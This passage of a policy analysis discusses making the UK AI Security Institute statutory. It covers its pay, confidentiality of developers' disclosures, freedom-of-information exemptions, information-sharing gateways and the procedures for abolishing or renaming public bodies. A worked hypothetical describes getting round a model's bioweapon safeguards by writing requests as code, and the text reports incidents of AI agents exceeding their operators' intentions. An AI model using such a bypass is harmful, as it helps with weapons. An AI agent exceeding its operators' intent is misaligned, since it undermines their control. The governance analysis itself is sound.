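Leaving the civil service would remove the nationality rules, but would not automatically allow higher pay, because ministers apply pay guidance to most arm's-length bodies too. ARIA, which hires its own staff outside the civil service, has had wide freedom over their pay because ministers decided from the start that it should be able to compete with universities and industry for the people who run its research programmes. As a corporation, AISI would have the same freedom only if ministers granted it, and that freedom would be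 more secure if it were written into the Act rather than the framework document.

ARIA's freedoms have not kept AI companies from recruiting its leaders. Its chair, Matt Clifford, whose move to Anthropic had alarmed MPs, resigned on 6 September 2026 but agreed to stay until 6 November. McDonald (2026), the science minister, set out the conditions in a letter to Chi Onwurah. Clifford had to stay out of decisions that could give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit. ARIA could not agree any partnerships with the company in that period, and it had to report to the department every fortnight on how it used these safeguards. ARIA could work around such restrictions for two months because it funds research in many fields, but AISI could not, because testing Anthropic's models is a central part of its job.

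## Who may see what developers disclose

Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic raised a question about information as well as money. In September 2026 the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government what stopped people from passing on commercially valuable information that ARIA had learned through its funding. The question is more pressing for AISI, which learns the secrets of a few companies that are direct competitors.

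In June 2026 the AI Security Institute's website described early access to models and "privileged access to their development approaches". In an earlier blog post, the institute wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had given it details of tools and safeguards that were not public. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, receives models with reduced safeguards so that its staff can see what a model will do without them.

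A statutory testing body would probably hold all of this, along with information about unannounced abilities, the company's computer security and launch dates. Rivals and share traders would want the commercial plans, and criminals and foreign states would want the safeguard weaknesses.

How long a weakness needs to stay secret depends on where it lies. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), by the defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes a model (the trained network) from the system around it, which includes safety filters. A developer may be able to repair a filter in days, after which the flaw is of little use to an attacker. A dangerous ability in the model itself may remain until the developer retrains it.

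### Contracts, confidence and official secrets

AISI gets its information under agreements with developers. In 2025 the government published general, legally non-binding memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, but the detailed testing terms do not appear to be public. In 2024 AISI said it would publish some of its results and leave out material that is proprietary or sensitive for national security. Outsiders therefore know roughly what AISI will hold back, but not whether a developer can veto publication.

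The law of confidence protects secrets even where a contract does not mention them. The usual test comes from *Coco v A. N. Clark (Engineers) Ltd* (1968), which HSE's guidance *Breach of confidence* cites. The information must be confidential, the recipient must have known they had a duty to keep it confidential, and they must have used it without permission, normally to the owner's harm. A court can still allow a disclosure if the public interest in it is strong enough, as it might be for a warning about a serious danger.

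Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, a civil servant can go to prison for up to two years for a damaging disclosure about defence or intelligence, or for releasing information likely to help someone commit a crime. Instructions for defeating a model's safeguards could easily count as the latter. The Act applies automatically to civil servants, but not to the staff of most outside bodies. If AISI left the civil service, ministers would probably need to bring its staff under the Act by order.

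### Freedom of information and the institute's form

The *Freedom of Information Act 2000* lets anyone ask a public authority for information it holds. The authority normally has 20 working days to release the information or explain its refusal, and the requester can complain to the Information Commissioner. AISI's legal form would affect whether the Act applied to it and how far ministers could intervene.

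| Form | Does the Act apply? | Who can decide that disclosure would inhibit frank advice? | Can a Cabinet minister override an order to disclose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directorate or executive agency | Yes, as part of its department | Any minister | Yes |
| Non-ministerial department | Yes | The person in charge of it | Yes |
| Non-departmental public body | Yes, once an Act or order lists it | A minister, or the body if a minister authorises it | Only if ministers have designated the body |
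| Company wholly owned by the government | Yes, except for information that ministers exclude by order | A minister, or the company if a minister authorises it | Only if ministers have designated the company |
| ARIA | No | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Unit of GCHQ | No | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Ministers have rarely used their power to override orders to disclose information, and the Supreme Court narrowed it in 2015 in a case about Prince Charles's letters to ministers. Departments can also withhold information about how they develop policy, under an exemption that other public bodies cannot use. If an independent AISI wrote to the Prime Minister, the government could claim that exemption for its copy of the letter, but AISI could not claim it for its own.

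When Parliament created ARIA in 2022, ministers left it off the Freedom of Information Act's list of public authorities, arguing that information requests would burden a small agency that needed to move quickly. Opposition MPs tried to add it but were outvoted. Critics pointed out that DARPA, the American agency that inspired ARIA, was subject to a similar law and received few requests. People can still ask ARIA's sponsor department, or the universities it funds, for the records they hold. A minister could add ARIA to the list by order, without a new Act.

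Developers might ask Parliament to treat AISI the same way. The Act's exemptions already protect their secrets, and this change would go much further by also letting AISI withhold its contracts, expenses and records of conflicts of interest. The Clifford affair shows why people might want to see the conflict-of-interest records. Moving AISI into GCHQ would have the same effect, because Parliament excluded the whole agency, including the NCSC, from the Act.

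### Which exemptions would protect a developer's secrets

Some exemptions are absolute, so the authority can refuse without weighing the public interest. For the others, it must release the information unless the public interest favours withholding it.

| What the exemption covers | Section | Public interest test? | Example from AISI's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information from or about security bodies | 23 | No | GCHQ's intelligence about an attacker |
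| National security | 24 | Yes | Test questions about biological weapons |
| International relations | 27 | Yes | Results that CAISI shared in confidence |
| Prevention of crime | 31 | Yes | A way round a model's safeguards |
| Information given in confidence | 41 | No | A developer's design documents |
| Trade secrets and commercial interests | 43 | Yes | A launch date |
| Disclosure that another Act forbids | 44 | No | Anything under a statutory confidentiality clause |

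Section 41 is an absolute exemption, but the public interest still matters, because the exemption applies only if someone could sue for breach of confidence over the disclosure, and a court would consider the public interest in such a case. It also covers only information that the authority obtained from someone else. A developer's design document clearly meets that condition, but a weakness that AISI's own testers discovered might not. If it did not, AISI would have to rely on the exemptions for crime, national security or commercial interests, all of which require it to weigh the public interest.

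Section 23 is the broadest of these exemptions. An authority has to show only that the information came from a listed security body or relates to one, not that disclosure would do any harm, according to the Information Commissioner's Office guidance *Section 23*. The list includes GCHQ, MI5 and MI6, and a minister can sign a certificate that settles the point unless someone successfully appeals. AISI's work with the NCSC on incidents involving AI agents could therefore exempt many of its records from disclosure, whatever its legal form.

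Section 24 covers national security information that does not fall under section 23. The ICO's *How sections 23 and 24 interact* warns that citing either exemption can itself reveal information. If AISI refused a request under section 23, the requester would learn that a security body was involved.

Parliament could add AISI to the section 23 list, as it has done with other bodies, including the National Crime Agency. That would be excessive, because any record about AISI held by any public authority would then have an absolute exemption. The public would have little reason to trust the published findings of a body that secretive.

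### Confidentiality clauses in other regulators' Acts

Section 393 of the *Communications Act 2003* prohibits anyone from disclosing information that Ofcom obtained by using its powers about a business that is still operating, unless the business consents. Breaking this rule is a crime that carries up to two years in prison.

The Act then lists exceptions, known as information gateways, which set out who may receive the information and for what purpose. Ofcom can disclose information to carry out its own functions, or to help a minister, the CMA or a coroner carry out certain functions. It can also do so for criminal investigations and to meet Britain's international obligations. Ministers can add recipients if both Houses of Parliament approve.

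HSE's clause, section 28 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, also limits what some recipients can do with the information. A police officer may use it only in connection with safety law, public health, public safety or the safety of the state. The section also requires inspectors to give workers facts about dangers at their workplace if the workers need those facts to stay adequately informed.

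The two clauses have opposite effects on freedom of information requests. XpertHR's *The disclosure of information* describes a proposal to relax HSE's ban to reflect the Freedom of Information Act's presumption in favour of openness. Parliament's rules now lift the ban for public authorities covered by the Act, so HSE needs another exemption to refuse a request. Ofcom's clause has no such exception, so Ofcom can refuse under section 44 without weighing the public interest. According to HSE's *General principles*, its policy is to release information that serves a positive safety purpose, unless the law or an exemption prevents it.

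For AISI, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) clause in Part 9 of the Enterprise Act 2002 would be a better starting point than Ofcom's or HSE's ban on disclosure. Those bans mainly protect information that the regulators obtained by using legal powers, which AISI does not have. A clause copied from them might not cover anything that a developer volunteered. The CMA's clause covers information that the CMA receives in connection with its functions, whether volunteered or not. Before disclosing anything, the CMA must also consider whether disclosure is necessary and whether it could significantly harm a company's legitimate interests.

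Two Acts protect nuclear information. The Energy Act 2013 restricts what the ONR and others may do with information the ONR obtains through its powers. The Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 makes it a crime for anyone, not just a regulator's staff, to disclose information that might prejudice the security of a nuclear site, if they intend that result or are reckless about it. The maximum sentence is seven years.

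A similar offence could cover stolen model files and unpatched weaknesses in safeguards. But it might deter independent researchers from publishing flaws they find in AI models, which they often do because a developer has ignored their private warnings. It would need a defence for responsible research.

A regulator can keep companies' secrets and still explain its decisions. The MHRA does this by routinely removing confidential details from the assessments it publishes. AISI's task would be harder, because a published list of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker, whereas the side effects listed for a drug help doctors.

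### One weakness in an unreleased model

Suppose AISI is a statutory body with a disclosure clause like Ofcom's. Three weeks before a new model's launch, it finds that users can get round the model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons by writing their requests as computer code. AISI tells the developer, which starts work on a fix but does not consent to AISI telling anyone else.

| Who could AISI tell? | Directorate or executive agency | Statutory body |
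|---|---|---|
| Ministers | Yes | For functions listed in the Act |
| Intelligence agencies | Yes | Yes |
| Other regulators | Perhaps, depending on the agreement and the law of confidence | Those named in the Act, or where telling them serves AISI's own functions |
| The US government | Perhaps, depending on the agreement | Through a gateway for overseas bodies, if the Act has one |
| Parliament | If ministers agree | In a report that the Act allows |
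| The public | If ministers agree and the agreement allows it | In a report that the Act allows |

A directorate or an executive agency could immediately tell its minister what developers had disclosed. A statutory body would need a legal power to share that information, known as a gateway. Ofcom's gateway covers ministers only when they are carrying out certain functions. An Act for AISI should include protecting public safety and national security among those functions, because otherwise ministers could be allowed to see less than GCHQ.

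GCHQ could see secrets that a developer shares with AISI, whichever legal form AISI takes. Under the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008, anyone may give the intelligence agencies information to help them do their work, without breaching a duty of confidence or most other legal restrictions.

**Other regulators.** The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) oversees laboratories that handle dangerous germs and might want to warn them. A directorate would have to check whether its agreement with the developer allowed it to tell HSE. If it didn't, the directorate might argue that the public interest justified doing so anyway. Staff of a statutory body could check whether the Act allowed them to tell HSE, which is quicker and safer with three weeks to go. They could also warn rival developers whose models might have the same weakness, if protecting the public was one of the body's functions.

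An American developer may already have told the US government, through CAISI, what it tells AISI. CAISI's latest testing agreements with companies support information-sharing, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*, and CAISI and AISI have tested models jointly. The decision to share is harder when a developer has told only AISI. The company might fear that the US government would use the finding to block its launch, while AISI's leaders might think that an ally needed to know about a biological weapons risk.

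The Online Safety Act 2023 offers a model for sharing information overseas. It lets Ofcom share information with foreign regulators that ministers have listed, including those of Australia and Ireland. The recipient cannot use the information for another purpose or pass it on without Ofcom's consent or a court order. In practice a British Act could not force an American agency to obey these limits, so AISI would have to trust the agency or withhold the details.

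This will matter more if other governments start to rely on AISI. The Prime Minister's Office announced in November that Burnham was opening AISI's expertise to other countries. An American developer might accept AISI telling Washington about its models' weaknesses but object to AISI telling every G20 member. A list of approved recipients, which Parliament could debate, would answer that objection better than a private agreement would.

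**Parliament and the public.** Ministers would decide what a directorate or agency told MPs. A statutory body with a clause like Ofcom's could include the finding in a report, because that clause does not limit what Ofcom may put in the reports its Acts provide for. It is less clear what the body's chair could tell a committee. Parliamentary privilege protects witnesses, but a cautious chair facing a criminal ban on disclosure might still refuse to answer, so the Act should expressly allow such answers.

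A journalist who asked for the finding under the Freedom of Information Act would probably be refused, and the launch would happen before the 20 working days allowed for a reply were over. An appeal can take much longer. The OBR's note to Kwasi Kwarteng, for example, became public ten months after it was written. Freedom of information can help people find out afterwards whether ministers ignored a warning, but it is too slow to warn the public before a launch.

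### Candour and accountability

A company that expects its weaknesses to be reported in the press will share less with AISI, or will wait to disclose them until they are fixed. AISI said that the deep access OpenAI and Anthropic gave it, including non-public details, improved its tests. That is AISI's own account, but it is plausible, because testers who know how a safeguard works can better tell where to look for flaws.

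The argument for secrecy would be weaker if an Act required developers to cooperate. A company facing a fine could not simply withhold its model, though its staff could still answer questions as narrowly as possible. Confidentiality could therefore still encourage fuller answers, but the institute would no longer need to offer it to get any information at all.

Secrecy also makes it harder to judge the institute and the ministers it advises. DSIT wrote in 2023 that governments had a key role in providing "publicly accountable evaluations". If AISI misses a danger, or a minister ignores one that it found, a broad ban on disclosure protects them as well as the developer. AISI has itself had something embarrassing to disclose. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that AISI had reported one of the summer's incidents in which AI agents went beyond what their operators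 intended. AISI chose to report it, but future leaders might prefer to cite a confidentiality clause.

Publishing combined results avoids some of the conflict. In the same statement, Narayan cited AISI's finding that the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. This showed MPs how fast the danger was growing without exposing any company's secrets. HSE's clause allows disclosures that do not identify anyone, but there are so few frontier developers that a single finding would usually identify the company. If, in the week of a major launch, AISI reported that an unnamed new model had failed a test, readers would know which model it meant.

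A duty to publish on release day, modelled on the OBR's, would be a better compromise if it covered only a summary: the kinds of danger AISI had tested for, how serious its findings were and whether the developer had fixed them. In the example, the summary would mention a weakness in the safeguards against biological weapons, but not the trick of writing requests as code. AISI could publish the technical details once it was safe to do so. Security researchers already do something similar with software flaws; Google's Project Zero, for instance, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. AISI would need to be able to withhold a method for longer if nobody knew how to fix the problem.

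Such a duty would take priority over the confidentiality clause and any testing agreement, so neither a developer nor a minister could veto a summary. Developers would also know in advance what would become public, which should harm their candour less than unpredictable leaks or a minister's decision during a crisis. The duty would give legal force to part of one of Burnham's principles, that governments and the public should learn about the risks.

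AISI is the best choice to decide what to leave out of a summary, after hearing from the developer. The developer could ask a court to protect a trade secret. Ministers should have a say only over material from the intelligence agencies. The Act would also need a rule for models that a developer keeps for its own staff, because a summary due on release day would never appear for a model that is never released. For unreleased models, AISI could publish a yearly count of its serious findings.

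## What it takes to abolish, move or rename a public body

A duty to publish protects the public only while somebody holds it, so it matters how easily ministers could close AISI or change its role. That depends mainly on whether AISI has its own Act.

| Form | Who can close it | Who can move it between departments | Who can change its job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directorate | A minister | The Prime Minister | A minister |
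| Executive agency | A minister | The Prime Minister | A minister, by rewriting the framework document |
| Company or committee without an Act | A minister | The Prime Minister | A minister |
| Body with its own Act | Parliament, or ministers if the Act lets them | Usually the Prime Minister, who can change its sponsor | Parliament, for anything the Act fixes |

An Act protects a public body least against being moved. In July 2026 Ofcom and the ONR learned that they would answer to new sponsor departments, and neither change needed an Act. Parliament can also authorise a bigger move in advance. In 2023 it let ministers replace HSE as the building safety regulator by regulations, and they used this power to move the BSR out of HSE in January 2026.

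### An expired short cut

After a review of public bodies in 2010, Parliament passed the Public Bodies Act 2011. For a few years, it let ministers abolish, merge or alter the many statutory bodies it listed by order, without a new Act. An order is law that ministers write and Parliament normally accepts or rejects whole.

Under the procedure described in the Cabinet Office's explanatory notes, *Public Bodies Act 2011* (2011), a minister had to consult the body and wait at least 12 weeks from the start of the consultation before presenting a draft order and the reasons for it to Parliament. Both Houses then had to approve the order, and either could extend the scrutiny period to 60 days. The minister also had to be satisfied that the order did not remove "any necessary protection". In 2013 ministers used the procedure to abolish the Administrative Justice and Tribunals Council, which oversaw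 the tribunals that hear appeals against government decisions.

A Lords committee reviewed the first year of these orders and found that some departments, but not all, had consulted well, according to a summary by the trade union Prospect, *Lords committee reports on first year of the Public Bodies Act*.

Under section 12 of the *Public Bodies Act 2011*, every entry on the lists expired after five years, so the powers had lapsed by 2017. Ministers now need a new Act to abolish a statutory body, unless the body's own Act lets them do it by regulations.

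### Two bodies that ministers could change alone

Public Health England, an executive agency, was responsible for protecting people from infectious disease. On 18 August 2020, the health secretary, Matt Hancock, announced that he would replace it. MPs could question him, but they had no vote on closing the agency. The new UK Health Security Agency took over on 1 October 2021, and the work on obesity and smoking went mostly to a new office in the health department. The change took 13 months because the government had to reorganise thousands of staff during the Covid-19 pandemic, not because the law required a delay.

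The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation is a closer parallel to AISI. The government set it up inside a department in 2018 to advise on AI and data. It promised that year to put the centre on a statutory footing, but no bill followed. In September 2023 ministers let the centre's expert advisory board end, and in February 2024 they renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. They didn't have to repeal any legislation to make these changes, because the centre had never been given a statutory basis.

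Peter Kyle promised more than two years ago to put AISI on a statutory footing. The centre's history suggests that such a promise can lapse without any minister deciding to break it.

### Five bodies that needed an Act

Parliament had created or recognised each of the other five bodies in the table below, so ministers needed legislation to end them.

| Body | Ministers announced its end | Position in early December 2026 | Time from announcement |
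|---|---|---|---|
| Public Health England (no Act) | August 2020 | Closed October 2021 | 13 months |
| Audit Commission | August 2010 | Closed March 2015 | 4 years 7 months |
| Office of Tax Simplification | September 2022 | Abolished July 2023 | 10 months |
| NHS England | March 2025 | Still exists; bill in the Lords | Nearly 21 months so far |
| Payment Systems Regulator | March 2025 | Still exists; bill in the Commons | Nearly 21 months so far |
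| Ofwat | July 2025 | Still exists; no bill yet | 16 months so far |

The **Office of Tax Simplification**, which advised Chancellors on making taxes less complicated, took less time to abolish than Public Health England, despite having statutory status. The Treasury set it up in 2010, and Parliament put it into law in 2016. Kwasi Kwarteng announced its abolition in his September 2022 mini-budget. His successor, Jeremy Hunt, reversed most of the mini-budget but kept the abolition, which the Finance (No. 2) Act 2023 enacted the following July. Because a Chancellor has a finance bill every year, the need for legislation gave opponents of the abolition a debate but caused little delay.

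Ministers could not abolish AISI through a finance bill, because finance bills deal with tax. The Cabinet Office has no annual bill, so ministers would have to find parliamentary time for a separate bill or add a clause to another suitable bill.

The **Audit Commission**, which appointed auditors for English councils, took much longer to abolish. Eric Pickles, then Communities Secretary, announced its abolition in August 2010, but the Act that abolished it did not pass until January 2014. By then the Commission was much smaller, because in 2012 it had handed its remaining audit work to private firms and about 700 of its auditors had moved with it. The replacement system later developed a severe backlog, and for 2022–23 only about 1% of English local bodies published audited accounts on time. In 2025 ministers introduced a bill to create a Local Audit Office.

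In September 2024 the health minister Karin Smyth told MPs that the government would not look at changing NHS structures. Six months later it announced that it would abolish NHS England, the body that runs the health service in England. The government's reasons, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 1* (2026), are directly relevant to an arm's-length AISI. Smyth told the committee that creating an arm's-length body of this size had been a mistake, and that the route for carrying out ministers' intentions was "convoluted, and obstructed". Parliament had set up NHS England partly to reduce political interference, and ministers wanted to abolish it largely because that independence limited their control.

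The Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) accepts that it needs legislation to abolish NHS England. According to DHSC's *Health Bill abolishing NHS England equality impact assessment*, decisions on job cuts and on the design of the enlarged department will take effect after the bill becomes law. The government introduced the bill in May 2026, and UK Parliament's *Health Bill* (2026) shows that peers were still examining it in committee in late November.

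Parliamentary scrutiny seems to have saved a smaller body, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates failures in patient care without assigning blame. Its experts, like AISI's, depend on people telling them what went wrong. The bill that the government published in May would also have abolished this body, as Healthcare Management's *Government publishes Health Bill* reported. In October DHSC updated its fact sheet, *Health Bill* (2026), to explain that the bill would now preserve the body's status in law. Andy Burnham had become Prime Minister in between, which may have mattered as much as anything MPs or peers argued. But ministers had time to reconsider only because they needed a bill. They could have closed a directorate doing the same job before its supporters had organised.

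The **Payment Systems Regulator** oversees the networks that carry card payments and bank transfers. Ministers announced in March 2025 that they would abolish it to reduce overlap between regulators. They consulted that September, replied in April 2026 and in May introduced a bill that would transfer its functions to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms. UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) lists a minister's letter answering a peer's questions about future supervision costs, an example of the explanations ministers may have to give when they need a bill. The Commons was still examining the bill in committee in late November.

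Regulation Tomorrow's *PSR annual report and accounts 2025/26* (2026) reported in August that some of the regulator's staff had transferred to the FCA before the law changed and were doing the regulator's work from there under a service agreement. The regulator still holds its legal powers, but if MPs rejected the bill, they would be keeping an organisation whose staff increasingly worked elsewhere.

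**Ofwat**, the economic regulator of water companies, is the furthest from closing. In July 2025 Steve Reed, then Environment Secretary, confirmed that it would be abolished but would stay in place until its successor was ready. A white paper followed in January 2026. The ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament (2026) proposed a single regulator combining the functions of four existing ones. The King's Speech in May announced the bill, but the government had not introduced it by 2 December, according to the Liberal Democrats' press release *DEFRA Secretary should resign if Govt fails to deliver the Water Bill*.

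The five cases suggest that setting up a body by Act reliably leads to a debate and a vote, and usually some delay, when a government wants to change it. It does not make the body permanent. MPs have not yet rejected any of these abolitions, and in June Smyth pointed out that the Conservative opposition did not oppose abolishing NHS England. A government with a Commons majority can normally pass the changes it wants.

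The delay may also protect AISI less than it would a large organisation. Ofwat can keep setting water prices for years after ministers announce its abolition, because companies still have to obey it. AISI depends on specialists whom AI companies would gladly hire, and many might leave long before Parliament voted on its closure.

### From "Safety" to "Security"

Kyle announced AISI's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, while the Commons was in recess. He reported the change to Parliament ten days later in a written statement and a letter to the committee chair, Chi Onwurah. MPs had no vote, and the law did not require him to consult anyone.

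In the statement, Kyle (2025) presented the new name as a better description of what the staff had always done. That was partly true, because AISI had been testing whether AI models could help with biological weapons and cyberattacks since it opened. But Kyle now ruled out a focus on freedom of speech or on bias, which had been part of AISI's original job.

He also gave AISI more work. A new criminal misuse team would study crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse with the Home Office. Kyle (2025) wrote to Onwurah that he had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers had released the weights. In the same letter, he allowed that models could become dangerous without anyone misusing them. AISI evidently kept working on that risk, because its directors' letter to Burnham in November 2026 was mainly about losing control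 of AI.

Kyle assigned bias to other DSIT work, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a funding programme started by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The centre had been renamed a year before he did so, and DSIT ceased to exist in 2026. No Act requires any department to continue the programme.

Critics objected on different grounds. The Ada Lovelace Institute was concerned that bias had dropped out of AISI's scope. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, welcomed the signs that AISI might examine the risks of using frontier models in defence, but warned against superficial checks that would clear such systems before they were ready (Khlaaf, 2025). She also wanted safety evaluations to be independent of partnerships with industry. A statutory remit alone would not have resolved that complaint, because it concerns AISI's dependence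 on developers. In December 2025 an MP asked ministers to give safety and security equal weight.

A statutory remit probably would not have prevented Kyle's changes of February 2025 either. In July 2024 he had proposed a permanent remit to make AI safer, and an Act with that wording would have allowed all of them. AISI could have studied fraud, stopped studying bias and tested Chinese models while still making AI safer.

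An Act that listed AISI's subjects would have been a greater obstacle. If the list had included "discriminatory outputs", Kyle would have needed new legislation to remove that subject. He could still have asked AISI's leaders to spend almost nothing on it, and they might well have agreed. If AISI had been an independent body, he would also have needed a power of direction to instruct it to test particular kinds of model, though a request would probably have been enough.

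The name would have been the easiest part to change. Parliament did not change the NHS Commissioning Board's legal name to NHS England until 2022, but the body had used that name since 2013. A minister could similarly have put "AI Security Institute" on the website while the Act still referred to an AI Safety Institute.

### Clauses that make closure harder

ARIA's Act contains the most explicit protection. The Secretary of State can dissolve the agency by regulations, but not until February 2032, ten years after the Act passed, and must consult ARIA first. When the government introduced the bill in 2021, it argued that high-risk research requires patience and that ARIA needed "long-term security", according to Times Higher Education's *Ministers give ‘high-risk’ science funder 10 years to prove worth* (2021).

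ARIA's ten-year clause protects it less than it first appears to. Parliament can repeal the clause at any time, because no Parliament can bind a later one. A minister could also leave ARIA in existence with very little money. After 2032 ministers will be able to close ARIA by regulations, which take much less parliamentary time than a bill. Ministers need a new Act to abolish Ofwat, even though Ofwat's Act sets no minimum life, so ARIA's ten years are better understood as a limit on an unusually easy procedure for closing it.

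A ten-year minimum would be hard to justify for AISI. An ARIA project may take most of a decade to succeed or fail, whereas AISI's tests produce results within weeks, and MPs could judge after a few years whether the tests were useful. A six-year minimum would be enough to ensure a general election before ministers could close the institute by regulations, since a Parliament lasts no more than five years.

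A duty to consult is a small burden and worth having, but the Lords committee found that not all departments consulted well under the 2011 Act. Parliament could strengthen the duty by requiring ministers to publish AISI's full reply to the proposal at least 12 weeks before any vote. AISI's main product is frank advice, so its reply might be the most useful document in the debate.

Parliament could also protect the work separately from the organisation. The bill to abolish the Payment Systems Regulator moves its functions to the FCA and, according to the regulator, preserves their substance and scope. An AI Act could require the Secretary of State to assess frontier models, and to do so through AISI for as long as AISI exists. If a later government closed the institute, ministers would still have to produce the assessments, or ask Parliament to repeal the duty and explain why the assessments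 were no longer needed.

A clause along these lines would combine the protections:

> The Secretary of State may by regulations dissolve the institute, but not within six years of this Act passing. Before laying draft regulations, the Secretary of State must consult the institute and publish its response. The regulations must transfer the duty to assess frontier AI models to another public body or to the Secretary of State.

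This would make closure slower and more public than it is now, but ministers would not need to find parliamentary time for a bill. They could still underfund the institute, as they did HSE.

### The argument for a body that is easy to reshape

Ministers have changed AISI's job repeatedly since 2023, and much of the change was sensible. The taskforce became a permanent institute within seven months. AISI added a criminal misuse team in 2025, and in October 2026 it began working with the NCSC on incidents involving AI agents. Parliament would have struggled to predict these changes in a 2023 Act. If each one had needed a bill, AISI might not have had permission to study agents by the time they began breaking into real systems.

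Replacing a statutory regulator can take years. The Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Reforming the water sector* (November 2026) described the new framework for water regulation as "a major legislative exercise" and called for it to be in place by 2030, five years after ministers announced Ofwat's end. An AI institute that took as long to redesign would spend much of that time working under an outdated law.

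The environment department has suggested giving itself powers to amend Acts so that it can move faster. The committee accepted this, provided the powers are clearly and narrowly defined. The same condition is reasonable for AI, because a minister with a broad power to rewrite AISI's functions would have nearly as much control as Kyle had in February 2025.

The need for flexibility is therefore a good argument against writing a detailed list of tests into an Act, but not against establishing AISI in statute or giving it a general safety duty. HSE has enforced the same broad duty since 1975 in industries that hardly existed then. Parliament could let ministers add subjects to AISI's remit by regulations, but require an Act to remove any. Kyle could then have added fraud within weeks. The drawback is that the list would tend to grow, and a small institute could end up with more duties than it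 could carry out well.

Frequent reorganisation also causes problems. In the NHS debate the Conservative MP Caroline Johnson quoted Ara Darzi, whose 2024 review of the health service called constant reorganisations "costly and distracting". A body that ministers can easily reshape may find it harder to recruit people with other offers, because nobody can tell them what the job will be in two years.

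### Congress's attempt to put CAISI into law

AISI's American counterpart has a similar history. It opened under Joe Biden as the AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a science agency of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) without a vote in Congress.

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives' science committee voted unanimously in June 2026 for a bill to put CAISI into law. The bill would keep CAISI inside the science agency, so its legal form would hardly change, but would rename it again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. If the bill became law, a later administration would need Congress to abolish the centre, whereas a British minister can close AISI without legislation.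 After the committee vote, the bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. In the American system an authorisation permits spending, and Congress decides separately each year how much to provide. For 2026 it had provided up to $10 million. AISI, which has no Act, was due to receive £60 million in 2026–27, so generous funding evidently does not have to go with statutory status.

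Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, called the $20 million insufficient and proposed $100 million. He also proposed removing a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. He withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right figures, and the committee's chair promised to work on the funding level later. A British bill could avoid that difficulty by putting AISI's existence and duties in statute but not its budget or staff numbers.

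Obernolte was also working with a Democrat, Lori Trahan, on a broader draft that would combine CAISI's statutory status with rules on frontier model safety and a provision overriding many state AI laws. Few members of Congress object to the centre itself, but many could object to overriding their states' laws, so combining the two could delay both. Putting AISI's statutory footing into a large British AI bill would carry the same risk. A short bill about the institute alone would give opponents much less to oppose.
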